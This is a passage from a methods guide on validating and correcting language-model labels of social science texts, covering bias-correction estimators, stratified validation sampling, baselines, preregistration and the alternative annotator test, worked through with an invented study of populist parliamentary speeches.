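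For party B, *π* is 500 / 10,000, or 1 in 20, so each human-labelled tweet stands for 20 tweets. A false alarm in the sample gets the corrected label 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19, and a missed hateful tweet gets 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20. These numbers make no sense for single tweets, but their average is right. The corrected labels add up to 2,800 + 20 × (21 − 59) = 2,040, so their average is again 20.4%. The researcher can use them in a regression.

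The two methods agree here because every tweet had the same chance of selection. Dividing by *π* also works when the chances are unequal, so the researcher can have people label more of the difficult or rare texts. But she must know the probabilities, so neither correction works if she picks examples because they look interesting.

Neither method requires the model to be accurate, but the researcher gains more when it is. With 500 human labels alone, the estimate for party B has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The correction leaves it at about 1.8, because a model that is wrong on 16% of the texts adds almost no information. If the model were wrong on 4%, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, a precision that would otherwise require around 2,000 human labels.

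Keeping the model's probabilities can also help. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that using all of them, instead of only the most likely label, can materially change how precise the corrected estimate is.

### Are the corrections better than human labels alone?

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using 25 to 1,000 human labels. Replacing the model's labels with human ones only where these were available helped little. It still produced false positives for 30 to 38% of the hypotheses that were not significant when tested with human labels alone. The corrections removed most of the excess false positives. The best one, which also chose the texts for people to label, lowered the rate to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels.

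However, the corrected analyses missed more effects, with Type II error rates up to 60 percentage points higher than the uncorrected mixture. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave a combined risk of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used a language model. Even 100 human labels alone produced fewer false positives than the uncorrected model labels. Baumann and colleagues therefore advise researchers to prioritize human labels.

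Baumann and colleagues' argument for using 100 human labels is based only on avoiding false positives, but a sample this small often misses real differences. With 50 texts from each group, a true difference between 20% and 30% would reach significance only about one time in five. They also say that labels from strong models can reduce the overall risk of error when very few human labels are available.

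Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues judged the corrections more favourably. They used four datasets, with labels from BERT, DeepSeek V3, Phi-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and at least 200 expert labels. They measured how close the regression coefficients came to those from a fully hand-labelled dataset. On average, both corrections came closer than the expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size, and the team could not explain why.

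The two studies measure different things. An estimate can be closer to the truth on average and still have a confidence interval that includes zero, which Baumann and colleagues would count as a missed effect. The studies also used different tasks and models, and the calculation for party B shows how much depends on the model's accuracy. Work that Camuffo and colleagues cite also found that adding model labels to a validation sample gives more precise estimates, especially when the labels are reliable. The corrections are worth using if the model is good at the task, but if it is mediocre, they protect against its errors while adding little information beyond the human labels.

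Small samples cause a further problem when a result depends on a few unusual texts. Yue and Vance studied whether longer threads are more toxic. Comments from small threads have the most influence on this estimate, but a random sample contains few of them. In simulations with at least 250 human labels, nominal 95% intervals from a tuned version of prediction-powered inference contained the true value in only 55% of trials in the worst case, compared with 79% for design-based supervised learning. Yue and Vance's method has people label more of the influential comments, and its intervals kept their nominal coverage. With this method, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the rise in toxicity found with Haiku's labels.

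All these corrections move the estimate towards what the human labellers would have found, including their mistakes and their readings of disputed texts. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes to do without such labels by comparing at least three imperfect annotators, human or model. This could help where expert labels are too expensive, but comparing annotators cannot reveal a mistake they all make. For example, all seven language models that Yue and Vance tested too readily treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity.

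## A test plan that guards against overstated results

Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling social science texts with language models. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, 48 ignored validation. A sound test takes only a few hundred human labels, but the order of the steps matters because labels already used to choose a prompt can't show how well that prompt works on new texts.

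In this invented project, a researcher wants to label 100,000 parliamentary speeches as populist or not, mainly to compare governing parties with the opposition. She can pay for 1,000 human labels, where one label is one person's judgement of one speech. She spends them like this:

| Use | Speeches | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot of the codebook, three coders | 40 | 120 |
| Development set, one coder per speech | 280 | 280 |
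| Held-out set, one coder per speech | 400 | 400 |
| Two more coders on 100 of the held-out speeches | (same speeches) | 200 |

### Write the codebook and measure agreement

Under the codebook, a speech is populist if it sets ordinary people as a whole against a corrupt or self-serving elite. Three trained students separately label 40 speeches, which the researcher picked to include many that look borderline. The students then discuss their disagreements, such as whether an attack on one corrupt minister counts, or a speech that quotes a populist slogan to mock it. The researcher adds the answers to the codebook and doesn't change it after that. Without this step, a low score might reflect a vague category rather than a poor model.

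Fang and colleagues advise setting a target for the model's agreement with the gold labels before testing it, based on what the study needs.

Forty hand-picked speeches are too few, and too unusual, to measure agreement well. The researcher therefore reports Krippendorff's alpha from the 100 held-out speeches that all three students later label with the final codebook. For a similar check, Xu and colleagues gave their extra coders a small sample and no time limit, so that fatigue would not make the task look harder than it is. The write-up also includes the codebook and describes the coders' training.

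### How many speeches the test needs

If a classifier gets a share *p* of *n* random texts right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Texts | Margin, in points either way |
|---|---|
| 20 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 7.8 |
| 200 | 5.5 |
| 400 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many texts. For recall, *n* is the number of texts that belong to the class. If 5% of speeches are populist, 400 random speeches contain about 20 populist ones. The researcher would know the classifier's accuracy to within four points, but its recall on populist speeches only to within about 17 points. The formula is also crude for such small numbers. If the classifier catches 16 of the 20, the Wilson interval, a better approximation, puts its recall between 58% and 92%.

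### Draw a random sample, with extra speeches from the rare class

The researcher doesn't yet know which speeches are populist, but she can sample more of the likely ones. She uses a model that needs little compute to flag every speech that might be populist. It flags 20,000 speeches, and she draws half of her sample at random from these and half at random from the other 80,000. This is stratified sampling, and the two groups are the strata.

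Suppose that 23% of the flagged speeches are populist and 0.5% of the others. A held-out set with 200 from each stratum then contains about 47 populist speeches instead of 20. But 47 out of 400 is 12%, more than twice the true share, so each speech needs a weight:

weight = speeches in the stratum / speeches sampled from it.

Each flagged speech in the sample represents 20,000 / 200 = 100 speeches, and each unflagged one represents 80,000 / 200 = 400. With 46 populist speeches in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample, the estimated total is 46 × 100 + 1 × 400 = 5,000, or 5% of the corpus. These weights are necessary for every score that describes the whole corpus.

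At a recall of 80%, stratifying reduces the expected margin on recall from about 17 points to 12. A simple random sample would need about 800 speeches to reach that margin. But if the filter flagged only two thirds of the populist speeches, the margin with stratifying would still be about 16 points.

Random selection within each stratum prevents the researcher from testing only on clear cases that somebody picked as good examples. She reports the filter, the size of each stratum and the weights. If she plans to compare two parties, she should also check that both are well represented, since Fang and colleagues recommend stratifying the gold labels by any subgroup the analysis will compare.

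### Split it before anyone looks

The researcher randomly assigns speeches to the development and held-out sets and removes near-duplicates that appear in both. A colleague keeps the held-out labels until the end.

Fang and colleagues divide labelled data into three parts. Researchers read errors and rewrite prompts on the first, compare a fixed list of prompts on the second, and score the best prompt on the third. In this study, the first part contains the 40 pilot speeches and 40 speeches from the development set, and the second contains the other 240 development speeches. Fang and colleagues suggest keeping 20 to 30% of the labelled texts for the final score, but the researcher keeps 56% because populist speeches are rare and she will need the same labels to correct her final estimates. She reports how many speeches, and how many populist ones, each part contains.

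### Fix the baselines

Three baselines show whether the prompted model is worth using:

- Always answering "not populist" is right 95% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.49.
- A logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts shows how much of the task depends on vocabulary.
- A fine-tuned encoder shows what the labels can teach a small language model.

The researcher chooses the settings of the two trained classifiers by cross-validation. She divides the development speeches into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. She then trains both classifiers on all 320 speeches. Only about 40 of these are populist, which is near the lower limit for training an encoder, so she trains it with several random seeds and checks that no run gives every speech the same label. Populist speeches are also overrepresented in the training data, which would make the classifiers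 label too many other speeches populist, so she uses the weights when choosing their thresholds.

Without baselines, the researcher might credit the language model for a score that a word-count classifier could match. She reports the scores of all three baselines, including any that beat the language model.

### Compare prompts on development data only

On the first 80 speeches, the researcher can change the prompt as often as she likes. Reading the model's explanations helps. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, a model rated students' goals too high on specificity because it also counted whether they were measurable, which the codebook treated as a separate quality. Agreement (alpha) was 0.22 on the first ten conversations and reached 0.89 after revisions.

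McLaren and colleagues recommend a fixed order for the comparison: shortlist models by cost, test them with a plain prompt and no examples, keep the best, try adding examples, and try other prompt styles only if the result is still too poor. This order saves work, but they also found that the effect of each choice depends on the others. A model that needs examples, as DeepSeek R1 did on one of their tasks, would be eliminated before it was tested with any.

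With only three models, the researcher can test every combination. She lists six set-ups, each model with and without examples, and runs them all on the 240 selection speeches. The examples come from the first 80. Only about 28 of the 240 speeches are populist, so recall is uncertain by about 15 points, and a three-point difference between two prompts means very little. When set-ups are this close, she chooses the cheapest. She reports all six scores so readers can see how much the choice mattered.

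### Freeze everything

Before opening the held-out labels, the researcher writes down the exact model version, the prompt, the temperature, the rule for turning output into a label, and that unreadable answers count as errors. She adds the planned comparisons and regression, then posts the document to a public registry with a date. This preregistration makes it much harder to search for a prompt that produces the hoped-for difference between parties. Baumann and colleagues recommend it together with a report of every configuration tried.

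A closed model may change after it is tested, so the researcher mixes the 400 held-out speeches into the full corpus and has the model label everything in one batch. The test score then applies to the same version of the model that labeled the rest of her corpus.

McLaren and colleagues want every study to report:

- the model's name, version and size
- its quantisation, meaning how coarsely the software rounds the weights to save memory
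- the prompt
- the sampling settings, such as temperature
- whether the prompt contained examples, and how the researchers chose them
- the hardware
- running time and energy use.

These details help others repeat the labelling, but readers can't use them to judge the quality of the test. For that, they also need the number of gold labels, the coders' agreement, how the researcher split the data and a margin of error for each score. McLaren and colleagues acknowledge that their scores come from single runs without confidence intervals.

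### Score the held-out set once

Here is the invented result for the frozen prompt:

| | Flagged (weight 100) | Unflagged (weight 400) | Estimate for the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populist speeches caught | 38 | 0 | 3,800 |
| Populist speeches missed | 8 | 1 | 1,200 |
| False alarms | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

Recall is 3,800 / 5,000 = 76% and precision is 3,800 / 4,800 = 79%. Without the weights, recall would seem to be 38 / 47 = 81%. The margin on recall is about 16 points, wider than the planned 12, because the one unflagged populist speech represents 400 speeches. If the model had caught it, recall would have been 84%.

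The researcher reports the score even if it is disappointing. If she then improves the prompt, she needs new held-out labels to test it, because these 400 have become development data.

### Compare two classifiers on the same speeches

Suppose two classifiers label the same 400 texts. The first gets 340 right (85%) and the second gets 320 (80%). They are both right on 310 texts and both wrong on 50. Only the first is right on 30, and only the second on 10. The 5-point difference comes entirely from those 40 texts, and its margin of error is 3.1 points, so the first classifier is very probably better. Treating the results as two separate samples would give a margin of 5.3 points, and the difference would look as if it could be chance.

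The paired bootstrap applies this reasoning to scores that have no simple formula, such as macro-F1:

1. Draw 400 texts at random from the 400, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. In a stratified sample, draw 200 from each stratum.
2. Compute both classifiers' scores on this same draw, using the weights, and note the difference.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

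If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The method only reuses the texts in the sample. The researcher's sample contains a single unflagged populist speech, which about 37% of the draws will leave out, so her interval for recall is rough. The interval also doesn't cover variation from retraining the encoder with another random seed.

Each extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive. Six set-ups make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, 15 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one "significant" difference 54% of the time. The researcher therefore names one main comparison in advance, the prompt against the encoder. To compare the prompt with all three baselines, she could use Holm's correction. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 / 3, the next with 0.05 / 2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first *p*-value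 above its threshold.

### Test whether the model could replace a coder

A score of 76% doesn't show whether another student would have done better. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether using a model is as good as recruiting another human annotator. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts.

The test leaves out each annotator in turn and compares how well the model and that annotator match the remaining annotators. With three student annotators and two categories, the result is a tie unless the model and the left-out student disagree and the other two students agree.

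Suppose that, with student A left out, A wins on 12 of the 100 speeches, the model wins on 8, and 80 are ties. A's average advantage *d* is (12 − 8) / 100 = 0.04. The test allows the model to be slightly worse, because it is cheaper, by an amount ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained students and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test statistic is

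*t* = (*d* − ε) / (*s* / √*n*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the results, counting +1 when A wins, −1 when the model wins and 0 for a tie. Here *s* is 0.45, so *t* = (0.04 − 0.15) / 0.045 ≈ −2.5 and the *p*-value is about 0.008. The model "beats" student A, although A won more often.

The researcher repeats this for students B and C and applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins when tests depend on one another. With three annotators, the strictest p-value threshold is 0.009. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, here two of the three.

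The outcome depends heavily on ε. If ε were 0.10 instead of 0.15, the *p*-value for student A would be about 0.09 and the model would lose that comparison. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model they examined passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose ε in advance and justify the choice.

A rare category causes a worse problem. If 5 of 100 random speeches are populist and the students agree on every speech, a program that always answers "not populist" loses 5 times and ties 95 times. Its *t* is about −4.6, so it passes easily. Calderon and colleagues describe this flaw and offer a version of the test that weights the texts so that each class counts equally. The researcher needs that version because this program would fail it. Careless annotators also make the test easier to pass, so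 the researcher should report how well they agree.

The original test also requires the same people to label all the texts, which is often impractical with crowd workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It uses a bootstrap to compare the agreement among three human labels per text with the agreement after the model's label replaces one of them. The model passes if disagreement rises by clearly less than 10%. In simulations with 100 texts, 88% of the models that were better than the human annotators passed, as did fewer than 5% of those that were worse. Tasks with only two labels, like this one, need more texts.

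Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) when they reasoned step by step. Choosing each model's best prompting method raised this to 47%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the methods were chosen on the same texts used for the test. Success depended mostly on the task. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90. Very low human agreement makes a pass meaningless. A model answering at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

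A model can pass the test and still give a misleading comparison between parties. Baumann and colleagues found that models that passed the original test could lead to wrong statistical conclusions. The test measures how often the model is a worse match than a person, but it doesn't measure whether the model's mistakes fall mostly on one party.

### Where the published advice differs

Baumann and colleagues recommend putting examples in the prompt, but the evidence better supports McLaren and colleagues' advice to test whether examples help. Examples barely changed the risk in Baumann and colleagues' own regression, and they hurt the two best models that McLaren and colleagues tested.

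The guides also disagree about rewriting the codebook for the model. Fang and colleagues encourage researchers to do this using the exploration data. McLaren and colleagues prefer to give the model the human coders' instructions unchanged, which keeps the comparison with people fair, and suggest that a separate test set is then unnecessary. But a researcher who chooses among several models still needs one, because the best model's score will be partly luck.

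The papers also differ on whether to use one set-up or many. Fang and colleagues select a single prompt and evaluate it. Baumann and colleagues warn against relying on one configuration and want results from several models and prompts. Camuffo and colleagues go further by planning several prompts, models and repeated runs from the start, then combining the labels. The researcher can combine these approaches by preregistering one main set-up and two alternatives, and publishing the difference between parties under all three so that readers can see whether it changes sign.

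Recommendations for how many labels to collect differ because they serve different purposes. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 texts for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator. McLaren and colleagues recommend a "few hundred" labels for choosing a model. Baumann and colleagues recommend as many expert labels as possible for the final hypothesis test.

Fang and colleagues treat agreement among human annotators as a guide to how well a model can do, whereas Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion. But they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, leaving an average alpha of 0.91. With so few low-agreement tasks, a correlation would have been hard to detect.

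### Choose a method

To compare parties, the researcher may not need a model to label the speeches. If she uses the 400 held-out labels to correct the model's labels, her estimate that 5% of speeches are populist has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. If she had used all 1,000 labels on different speeches, with the cheap model only as a filter, the margin would have been about 0.9 points. If she had used a ready-made prompt with the same errors and all 1,000 labels for the correction, it would have been about 0.7 points. Using labels to develop and test the prompt therefore reduced precision by more than the model improved it. All these margins double when she estimates the difference between two equally large groups of parties.

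The choice therefore depends first on whether the study needs a label for every text:

- Label by hand if the result is one share or one comparison and a random sample gives a small enough margin. Camuffo and colleagues also advise against model labels for decisions about individuals, such as hiring, and for concepts on which expert disagreement is itself meaningful. Populism comes close to the second case, so the results apply only to the codebook's definition.
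- Prompt a model if every text needs a label and there are fewer than a few dozen labelled examples per category. Keep a few hundred random labels to test the model and correct the estimates.
- Fine-tune if there are more examples than that, from the same corpus and codebook, and the trained model does at least as well as the prompt on development data. In a tie, a fine-tuned encoder is the better choice because it is cheap to run and the researcher can keep its weights.
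- Combine methods by confidence if development data show that a model's confident labels are much more accurate than its others. Keep the confident labels and send the rest to a stronger model or a person. Gupta's word-count classifier left about 30% of help-desk tickets for people. That share of this corpus would be 30,000 speeches, so here the second reader would have to be a model. The human sample must include confident labels too, because some of them will be wrong.

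If the results will go into a regression, any of the three automatic methods also needs the correction with human labels, no matter how high its held-out score is.
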